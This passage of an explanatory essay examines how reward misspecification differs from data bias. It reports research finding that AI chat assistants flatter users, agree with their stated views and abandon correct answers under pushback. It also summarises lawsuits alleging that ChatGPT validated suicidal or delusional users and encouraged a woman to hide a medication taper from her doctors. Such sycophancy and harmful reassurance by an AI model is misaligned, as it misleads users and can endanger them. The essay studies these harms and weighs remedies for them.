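| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
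| Live chat about a conflict of their own | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Changing the tone or the label did not significantly alter these effects. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants also rated the affirming replies as better, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice.

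The effects were smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. Willingness to make amends fell by about 10% there. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also left neutral replies out of the experiments because people often took them as approval, but without them we cannot tell how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism.

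*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In the main experiment, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks, those with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the assistant, by 0.19 standard deviations, but did not spend less time with other people. These effects are small, although three weeks is short compared with how long people may use an assistant.

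Agreement can also mislead without any flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an agreeable assistant offers examples that fit the user's theory instead of typical ones. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them, which is any increasing sequence. If someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the assistant suggests 8, 10, 12, the example fits both her guess and the true rule, so she becomes more confident in her guess without getting any closer to the rule.

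*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against general alarm. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings made more similar decisions after talking to it, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

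Their explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When they instructed it to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people's decisions were still no further apart than without a chatbot. So sycophancy did some harm, and an assistant without it might have helped more.

This result is compatible with the one on personal conflicts, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming assistant with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic assistant with no assistant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision problems, the chatbot also had a full description of the task, but in a quarrel it gets only one side's account.

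### Newer models and what users prefer

Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Naveed and Fain tested a 2026 model, GPT-5.4-mini, more closely. Without instructions about its manner, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions. If users were evenly divided, a model that ignored their views would agree about half the time. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, so the model could often keep a correct answer when challenged, but was less likely to do so by default. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and ChatGPT adds its own instructions, so these figures may not describe what ChatGPT users see.

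In two further studies, with 200 and 198 participants, Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy questions or improve an email with different versions of the assistant. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. With only about 50 people per version, the studies could easily have missed modest differences.

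Users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain found no significant preference for the deliberately sycophantic versions over the default, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Training on approval may therefore push assistants towards a moderate level of sycophancy and keep them there. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI proposed, would let many users choose a sycophantic assistant.

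### What the lawsuits allege

Researchers cannot ethically run controlled experiments on the worst outcomes, such as suicide or psychosis, and the public evidence about these comes mostly from lawsuits. A complaint contains only the plaintiff's side, and most of the claims below are allegations that no court has tested.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The mother of Austin Gordon, who died later that year, comes closer to alleging reward misspecification. She argues that OpenAI chose a design that fosters "unhealthy dependencies", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

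Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on 13 April 2026, but the dispute was about procedure, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had objected that a parallel suit over the mother's death was already under way in a state court. The judge let both suits continue and made no finding about what caused the deaths.

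*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. On October 27, the parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued over medical advice from GPT-4o.

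City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that a medical examiner found Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she expressed concern about coming off her medicine at least 158 times. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the tapering schedule and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI replied that the model was an older one that is no longer available. It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. No court has ruled on the claims.

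Even if a court found that the advice caused her death, that would not show that a reward for approval caused the advice. Such a reward would probably lead a model to reassure a worried user, but a model could also give a dangerous schedule because of a simple medical error. To determine which caused the advice, a court would need both the chats and evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

### How far assistants resemble feeds

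An assistant trained on thumbs-up data and a feed ranked by predicted likes both optimise a reaction that is easy to record and comes before most of the consequences. Williams and colleagues point out that companies train recommenders in the same way as assistants, by repeatedly releasing a model, collecting feedback and retraining it. If users return to whatever pleases them, companies have a similar commercial motive to please them in both cases.

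A flat subscription fee can weaken a company's motive to prolong use of its assistant. A subscriber pays the same each month however many questions she asks, and every extra answer adds to the company's computing bill. The company needs her to renew, so it has a reason to please her but not to keep her talking longer. Advertising gives a company a reason to lengthen conversations, as it does with a feed. Approval and time spent are separate proxies, and a company could improve one while the other got worse.

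A chat model also does most of its learning before release, whereas a recommender can update its estimate of a user's tastes daily. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. During training, the model usually can't identify individual paid raters, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. The assistant can still adapt to a user within a conversation or through stored memories. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Much of the difference from recommenders disappears if developers train often on feedback from identifiable users.

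Because developers train chat assistants in large steps, a bad update also reaches every user at once, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. But OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, whereas users of a social media feed still follow the accounts its ranking led them to after that ranking is switched off.

OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily. For a user who later regrets the advice she took, that would be a better reward than a thumbs-up, but it would help other people less. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel never rated the assistant's reply, and a user who still believes she was right may stay satisfied for years.

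## Whether these harms are distinct from data bias

One way to separate reward misspecification from data bias is to ask whether the harm would remain if the data were perfect. Better data help when a system has learned something false, for instance because it has few records of some group. But if OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings already recorded correctly what users liked, more of them would not have made ChatGPT less flattering.

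Suppose a feed can show one of two items. Item X, an advertisement for a miracle diet, is clicked by 20% of viewers and leaves each person who clicks worse off by 0.5 units of benefit. Item Y, a good recipe, is clicked by 10% and leaves each person who clicks better off by 1 unit. Per 1,000 views, X brings 200 clicks and a total loss of 100 units, while Y brings 100 clicks and a total gain of 100. A system that maximises clicks shows X. Its estimates of click rates may be exact for men and women, young and old, and more click data would not change its choice. An audit that compared groups would also find nothing wrong, because X harms every group at the same rate.

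Now suppose the system maximises benefit, which is the right reward, and chooses between Y and a third item, Z, with a known benefit of 50 per 1,000 views. It has thousands of records for most users but only 20 for a small group, whose members like Y as much as anyone. At a click rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 records shows a click on Y. The system would then estimate that Y is worth nothing to the group and show its members Z, which gives them half the benefit that other users get. With 1,000 records for the group, its estimate of the click rate would almost certainly fall between 7% and 13%, so it would show them Y, and the better data would remove the harm.

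*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a similar pair of cases. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague finds that his hiring model is much less likely to rate women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model behaves as before because it learned from people's ratings of candidates, and the new ratings are as prejudiced as the old ones.

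The hiring case shows that "perfect data" is ambiguous. It could mean perfect records of the ratings, which would leave the harm in place, or perfect records of how well each candidate could do the job, which would allow the engineer to remove it. The same goes for item X, since a system with accurate data on how much each person would benefit, and which maximised that benefit, would show Y. The test gives a clear answer only if we fix the target (the quantity the system predicts or maximises) and imagine perfect records of it. Much of the disagreement about whether a harm counts as data bias is about whether the choice of target is part of the data.

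### An algorithm that predicted costs accurately

The best-documented hard case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that it favoured white patients over Black patients who were just as ill. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

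The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is hard to measure, so the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records.

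They checked whether the score was *calibrated*, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. Write $R$ for the score, $C$ for the patient's later costs and $H$ for the number of active chronic conditions. For costs, the score passed:

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}].$$

In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the equation did not hold with $H$ in place of $C$. At the 97th percentile, above which patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

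The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score. To explain the cost gap, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even when they are insured, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out more generally, in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, that a calibrated model can still preserve a bias in the outcome it predicts.

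Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
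| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer who compared the three models on total costs would have chosen the first and had no reason to suspect a problem.

The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the target alone can achieve.

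When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. They reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

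If we hold the target fixed, predicting costs is a misspecified target under the perfect-data test. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". But they also describe the remedy as changing the data that developers feed the algorithm, specifically the *labels*, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. Both descriptions are right. The racial gap also had two causes. Predicting costs would probably not have produced it if Black and white patients had had equal access to care, and unequal access would have done less damage if the developers had predicted illness.

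A model trained on chronic conditions may still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care. Suresh and Guttag point out that a diagnosis is a biased proxy for having a condition when doctors diagnose some groups less reliably than others. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will also have fewer conditions on record than she really has.

Better data can even make the harm worse when the target is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters in the same case. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives an hour from the nearest clinic and so uses $6,000 of care a year, while the other uses $10,000. A model without their addresses might predict $8,000 for both and rank them equally. With their addresses, it can predict both costs correctly, but it then ranks the remote patient lower, so the patient who has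 more trouble getting care is less likely to be offered extra help.

### Is a bad proxy a kind of bias?

Suresh and Guttag think the phrase "biased data" covers too many different problems to help much in solving them. They divide the sources of harm into six categories, which can overlap.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect a world that people want to change | An image search for "CEO" shows few women because few chief executives are women |
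| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some group | Only 1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from China |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters | Police records of arrests stand in for crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that differ | A blood test for diabetes has different meanings in different ethnic groups |
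| Evaluation bias | The test data or the metric is unsuitable | Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the images in one benchmark for face analysis |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something else | Courts use scores for the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

More data is the obvious cure only for representation bias. Suresh and Guttag explain this by separating the choice of whom to record from the choice of what to record as a measure of the outcome people care about. Collecting more records changes who is sampled, but it doesn't correct a bad measure.

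In the click example, $Y$ is the viewer's benefit and $\hat{Y}$ is a click. Under this scheme, a reward for clicks has measurement bias, and so does a hospital algorithm that predicts costs. Reward misspecification would then be a kind of bias in the broad sense, though not one that a larger sample can correct.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) draw on the social sciences to reach a similar view in *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish a *construct*, such as a patient's need for care, from its *operationalisation*, which is how someone turns it into a number. They argue that many harms discussed as fairness problems come from a mismatch between the two. Jacobs uses the same framework in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), where she describes proxies as a special case of this kind of measurement and mentions predicting click-through rates to infer attention.

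A mismatch can do harm even when every record is correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault that Human Rights Watch reported in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which counted income over one-month periods starting from the date of the claim. A worker who received her monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and would then get less money in May. The designers could have found the fault before it affected anyone by checking whether the same person's measured income depended on when the period started.

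This check is one of several Jacobs and Wallach borrow from psychology and political science. They also recommend comparing a measure with other measures of the same construct, but only if those have been validated independently. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but this would not show that any of them measures crime. For the same reason, a video company that checked viewing time against clicks would learn little about whether viewers benefited. Asking viewers afterwards, as researchers did in the audit of Twitter's feed, is a better check.

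The measurement view thus offers practical ways to find a bad proxy, which the word "misspecification" does not. But it fits some of the earlier cases poorly. For example, a driving system may measure travel time and collision risk perfectly and still give too little weight to collisions.

Jacobs and Wallach would probably place this dispute outside measurement too. They distinguish disagreements about how to measure an agreed construct from disagreements about what the construct should mean, and call the latter debates about values. For instance, people may agree on how to count false alarms and still disagree about what makes a risk score fair. Jacobs and Wallach want such debates held openly, because expressing them in mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people most likely to be affected.

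Harms to third parties are also hard to describe as measurement faults. A perfect measure of how much users benefit would still omit the harm a false rumour does to a shopkeeper. Jacobs and Wallach's idea of validity includes the social consequences of using a measurement, so they could count her loss as a fault in the measure. But if every bad consequence counts as a measurement fault, developers can no longer tell from that label what to change.

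### Design choices that are not about data

Gilbert and colleagues instead put the boundary between the output risks of standard machine learning and the specification risks of reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that research on fair and safe machine learning had so far focused on faults in datasets and in supervised learning. The hospital algorithm is evidence against putting the boundary there, because it was an ordinary predictor with no reinforcement learning and its harm still came from its specification.

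Gilbert and colleagues' case for examining a specification before release is more convincing. Reviewers could have predicted the hospital algorithm's harm this way, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Auditing outputs can also expose a bad specification if the auditors use a different measure from the developer's. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by examining scores the algorithm had already produced, but they compared the scores with illness, whereas the usual check for such algorithms compares them with costs.

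Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that a model does not merely reflect bias in its data. Some model designs do more harm than others, and changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a research organisation, Hooker's examples of design choices include how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any individual in its data. Both choices can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data.

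Hooker shows that data are not the only source of bias, but not that the remaining harms come from the reward. Two developers could use the same data and objective and still get different results for a minority group. Dividing all harms into data faults and reward faults therefore leaves some out.

Some design choices, however, work much like a reward. Developers often choose the model with the highest average accuracy. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of users. One model is right 98% of the time for the majority and 60% for the minority, which averages 96.1%. Another is right 96% of the time for the majority and 90% for the minority, which averages 95.7%. A developer who maximises the average picks the first, so the minority loses 30 percentage points of accuracy and the majority gains 2. This can happen even when the data represents the population exactly, because the objective counts people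 equally and so lets a large group's small gain outweigh a small group's large loss.

### When the reward is what the company wanted

Another objection is that the reward is not misspecified, even though item X harms people. Suppose the company earns 0.3 per click from advertisers, on the same scale as the users' benefit. Per 1,000 views, X earns it 60 and Y earns it 30. The company sells clicks, so it has mismeasured nothing, and it would show X even if it knew exactly how much each viewer lost. On this view, calling the reward an error presents a conflict of interest as a technical mistake and leaves the correction to the company that profits from the reward.

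In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) urge researchers to look beyond bias to power, including the historical inequalities and working conditions behind a dataset. Their paper is about data, but the same criticism applies to a discussion of rewards that never mentions who chose them.

Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe's version bears more directly on objectives. As *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises it, an algorithm can treat people of equal "merit" equally and still reinforce inequality, because the decision-maker's objective defines merit. A feed that showed the diet advertisement to everyone equally likely to click on it would be fair in this sense. Kasy and Abebe propose instead examining how an algorithm affects inequality and who has the power to set its objective. *Disaggregated Interventions* itself addresses an easier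 case, in which the decision-maker already wants to reduce inequality and only has to work out how.

A company may indeed have no reason to correct a reward that suits it, but that reward can still be misspecified for the user. Stating whose interests the reward fails makes the conflict between the company and the user clear.

The hospital algorithm's focus on costs was partly deliberate. One aim of care programmes is to save money, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The reward was arguably wrong by the designer's standard as well as the patients', because the programmes work mainly by preventing health crises, and predicting avoidable costs might have served the health systems better than predicting total costs.

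A further test is therefore whether the designer would change the reward after learning of the harm. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the finding and began working with the researchers on a better target. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. In both cases, learning of the harm was enough to start a correction. By contrast, the company behind item X would learn nothing that affected its profits if it were shown the harm.

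The company's decision would change if the harm cost it enough money. Suppose a court or regulator charged it a fraction $f$ of the loss to users. X would then earn $60 - 100f$ per 1,000 views and Y would still earn 30, so the company would switch to Y once $f$ exceeded 0.3. Someone would first have to measure the harm, though. Losing subscribers who regretted their clicks could have the same effect, but only if they noticed the harm and had another service to switch to.

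### When data and rewards distort each other

The perfect-data test is a thought experiment in which the data improves and everything else stays the same. But a deployed system often helps produce its own data, as when arrest records guide police patrols and those patrols lead to new arrest records.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on district A, so police have recorded 60 arrests there and 40 in district B. Software now sends 80% of patrols to whichever district has more recorded arrests. The police make 100 arrests a month, divided between the districts in proportion to patrols. After one month, the totals are 140 in A and 60 in B, so A's share of recorded arrests has risen from 60% to 70%. After ten months, it is 78%.

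Cleaning the old records would not be enough. If the software started from 51 arrests in A and 49 in B, a difference that could easily arise by chance, A's share would still reach 77% after ten months. Correcting for the number of patrols would work better. If A gets 80% of the patrols, it has 80% of the arrests, so arrests per patrol are the same in both districts, as they should be if crime is equal. This remedy is still a better use of data, but an analyst would find it only by examining how the system's own decisions had produced the records.

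Correcting the data leaves the choice of reward open. A patrol that prevents a burglary by being visible may produce no arrest, so software that maximises arrests assigns no value to it. Suresh and Guttag note that the police may care most about missing as few high-risk people as possible, whereas people in the affected communities may care more about not being wrongly marked as high-risk. More accurate crime records would not settle which error is worse. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical concerns unresolved and can hide structural problems, such as officers not living in the neighbourhoods they police.

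The reward also affects which data the system collects. A system that maximises clicks shows the most-clicked item to nearly everyone, so it collects few records of how people respond to other items. If the company later based the reward on how much users benefit, the system would have the least data on the items that users had been missing. The Chinese short-video platform's sleep campaign appears to have exposed such a gap in the recommender's data on celebrity videos.

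It can then be pointless to divide the harm into a share from the data and a share from the reward. In the policing example, the skewed records matter because the software optimizes for arrests, which in turn keeps the records skewed. It is more useful to compare the effects of changing the data with those of changing the reward.

### Choosing a remedy

Mistaking a misspecified reward for data bias can waste effort or add to the harm. A company that treats the harm from an engagement reward as a data problem may collect more behavioural records, which would help it find the people most likely to click on a given item. Gilbert and colleagues observe that systems built on large amounts of personal data can sacrifice privacy and autonomy for profit, so collecting more data could harm users even if it did not fix the original problem.

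Comparing groups is another remedy that suits only some harms. Discrimination law and most technical measures of fairness test for differences between groups, so item X, which harms every group equally, would pass. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* warns, citing Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, that focusing on removing bias is likely to distract from other, possibly more important harms. But someone who looked only at the average benefit to users would miss the small group that was wrongly shown item Z.

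Changing the target often requires different data. The hospital algorithm's developers could not have predicted illness without records of illness, and a feed cannot rank by benefit unless somebody measures benefit. These measurements are often expensive, but they may not have to cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a tool called AEquity on the hospital case, using records of 1,024 patients (3% of those available), half of them Black and half white. The tool's developers report that samples this small were enough to identify which of the three targets (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions) produced the least bias.

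AEquity could compare only the targets already in the records. If nobody has recorded what matters to the people affected, a tool that chooses among existing labels can at best find the least bad proxy. For a feed, the tool might have to choose among clicks, viewing time and shares, when users would prefer a measure of whether they were glad they looked.

Investigators also need access to detailed data about a system to tell the explanations apart. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. With the scores alone, they could have shown that Black patients made up 18% of those selected, but not whether the cause was thin data, a bad target or a real difference in need. Outsiders rarely have this much information about a commercial system. They cannot tell from X's published ranking weights, for example, whether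 anyone was better off for seeing the posts.

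## Testing, documenting and replacing a reward

Developers have access that outsiders lack, so they can look for faults in a reward before and after they deploy the system.

### Before release

The easiest check is to list everyone the system will affect and what each of them could lose. For a video app, the list might include the viewer's sleep, people mentioned in the videos and the makers of slower videos. For each entry, the developer notes whether the reward accounts for it and, if not, how she would learn of any harm. (Knox and colleagues' sanity checks for driving rewards partly overlap with this one.) The list contains only what its writers thought of. A team designing a traffic controller, for example, may never think of diesel lorries.

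The developer can also remove one term of the reward at a time, retrain the system and see what changes, which engineers call *ablation*. Gilbert and colleagues describe a hypothetical controller that smooths traffic at a Californian freeway exit by advising automated cars how to drive. Its reward at each moment is

$$r = 25 - |25 - v| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(1 - h_i,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle ahead.

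The first term is 25 whatever the cars do, but without it the reward could never rise above zero. A collision ends the simulation, so a policy that could not hold traffic at exactly the right speed would then lose least by crashing at once. Removing the last term might change very little. A car that follows only half a second behind another lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the same as traffic moving 0.05 metres per second too slowly. If ablation confirmed this, the designers would know that the term gave hardly any protection against tailgating.

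Ablation can mislead when terms overlap. If a reward penalises both short gaps and hard braking, either penalty may be enough to keep cars apart, so a developer who removes them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it tested several changes to ChatGPT separately and missed their combined effect. Testing ten terms one at a time takes ten rounds of retraining, and testing every pair takes another 45. Ablation also cannot reveal a missing term, because it only removes terms already in the reward.

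*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with some missing terms by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as an exact statement of it. The method assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r$ is a candidate for the true one, then

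$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_r(\tilde r)\big).$$

Here $V_r(\tilde r)$ is the value, measured by $r$, of the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in those situations, and $\beta$ is how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

Suppose the designers of a video app are equally likely to want minutes watched at any hour or only minutes watched before midnight, and could write either as the reward. They write "any hour". If they were thinking only of afternoons, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so their choice doesn't show which one they want, and the odds stay even. At one in the morning, only the "any hour" reward counts minutes watched, so a system built to be cautious would stop the next video from starting, or ask.

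Now suppose the designers did consider late nights. Measured in minutes at any hour, the "any hour" reward produces behaviour worth 10 and the other reward produces behaviour worth 8. Measured in minutes before midnight, the values are 7 and 8. With $\beta = 1$, designers who want minutes at any hour would write the "any hour" reward 88% of the time, and designers who want only minutes before midnight would write it 27% of the time. If the designers wrote the "any hour" reward, the probability that they want viewing at any hour therefore rises from 50% to 77%.

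Inverse reward design can help with situations the designers never considered, but it doesn't protect interests they considered and ignored, such as the sleep of users whose late-night viewing benefits the company.

### While the system runs

Some harms take months to appear, but most product tests last a week or two. To detect these harms, a company can keep a *holdout group*, a random sample of users who stay on an old version or go without a feature while everyone else gets the change. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google reported that people who saw more or worse search ads gradually learned to ignore ads, an effect that short tests missed. Google then halved the amount of advertising on mobile searches. Fortunately, the long-run interests of the company and its users coincided in this case.

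When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept about 1% of users on a chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used this group to show that the ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

A company that keeps a holdout group must still choose the right measure, since viewing time can rise because a feed has changed people's tastes. Like the experiments with chronological feeds, a holdout comparison will miss any harm that reaches both groups. Detecting rare harms also requires very large groups. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% in the share of users with a serious sleep problem, a company would have to survey about 160,000 people in each group.

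Surveys can measure what viewing time leaves out, but only for people who answer. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, let users vote on each message. According to Gilbert and colleagues, users of its largest version reacted positively to about 4% of messages and marked about 1% as off-topic. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 viewers are glad they watched a video and 3,000 regret it, and that 5% of the first group answer a survey but only 1% of the second. The company receives 350 responses from glad viewers and 30 from regretful ones, so it estimates that 8% of viewers regret watching, when the true figure is 30%. A larger sample with the same response rates would produce the same error. Paying people to respond, or following up with those who did not, would help more.

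A company can also track outcomes that it deliberately leaves out of the reward. Gilbert and colleagues call these *oversight metrics*. One of their examples comes from MovieLens, a film recommender that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. The researchers track its monthly active users and logins but do not optimise for them, whereas many commercial platforms do.

Designers leave a measure out of the reward so that the optimiser gains nothing by distorting it. But if engineers try twenty versions of a feed and keep the one with the best wellbeing survey results, the survey becomes a second reward without any change to the code, like the business metrics that decide which reward YouTube uses. Using the survey only to block launches, with no credit for improvements, would reduce this effect but not remove it.

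### Ranking by ratings, choice or common approval

MovieLens shows what a feed can look like when it ranks by people's own judgements. Users give films between half a star and five stars, a model predicts their ratings of other films, and the site orders films by

$$0.9 \cdot \text{rank}(\text{predicted rating}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{rank}(\text{recent popularity}),$$

where each rank runs from 0 to 1. The researchers added popularity because it made users more satisfied.

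Asking people what they like takes up their time. MovieLens once required new users to rate 15 films before it would recommend anything. This took an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6% of people did not finish, so the site now asks them to choose among groups of films instead. Films are also unusually easy to rate, because people choose them deliberately and spend two hours watching each one. Few people would want to rate 150 posts a day. YouTube surveys a small share of viewers and trains a model to predict what the rest would say, so errors can come from the model as well as from the answers. Even accurate answers can have unwanted effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became calmer but contained fewer posts from political opponents.

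Another approach is to let users choose the ranking. On the social network Bluesky, the default feed is chronological, and anyone can build a different one and offer it to others. According to *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, 18,352 users had created 39,639 feeds, from simple keyword filters to machine-learning models. Which feeds people pin to their home screens is private, so the count does not show how many users left the default. These controls also serve only the person using them, so someone who enjoys insults can choose a feed full of them.

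*Bridging* tries to protect people on both sides by favouring posts that opponents approve of. X does this in Community Notes, a feature in which users write corrections to posts and rate each other's. Its published method models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ roughly as

$$\mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ is how generous the user is, $f_u$ is where she stands on the main line of disagreement among raters, and $f_n$ is how much a note appeals to one side. The system shows notes with a high $b_n$, which is the approval that remains after it has allowed for taking sides.

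The same method could rank a feed. Suppose 80% of users lean left and the rest lean right. A jibe pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and a local news item pleases 60% of each side. The jibe has 74% approval overall, so a popularity ranking puts it above the news. If $\mu$ and $b_u$ are zero, and $f_u$ is $1$ for the left and $-1$ for the right, then the jibe has $b_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.4$, while the news item has $b_n = 0.6$ and $f_n = 0$. Bridging ranks by $b_n$, so it puts the news first. But a well-sourced report of one party's misconduct might please the same people as the jibe, and bridging would demote it too.

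### Two trials of calmer feeds

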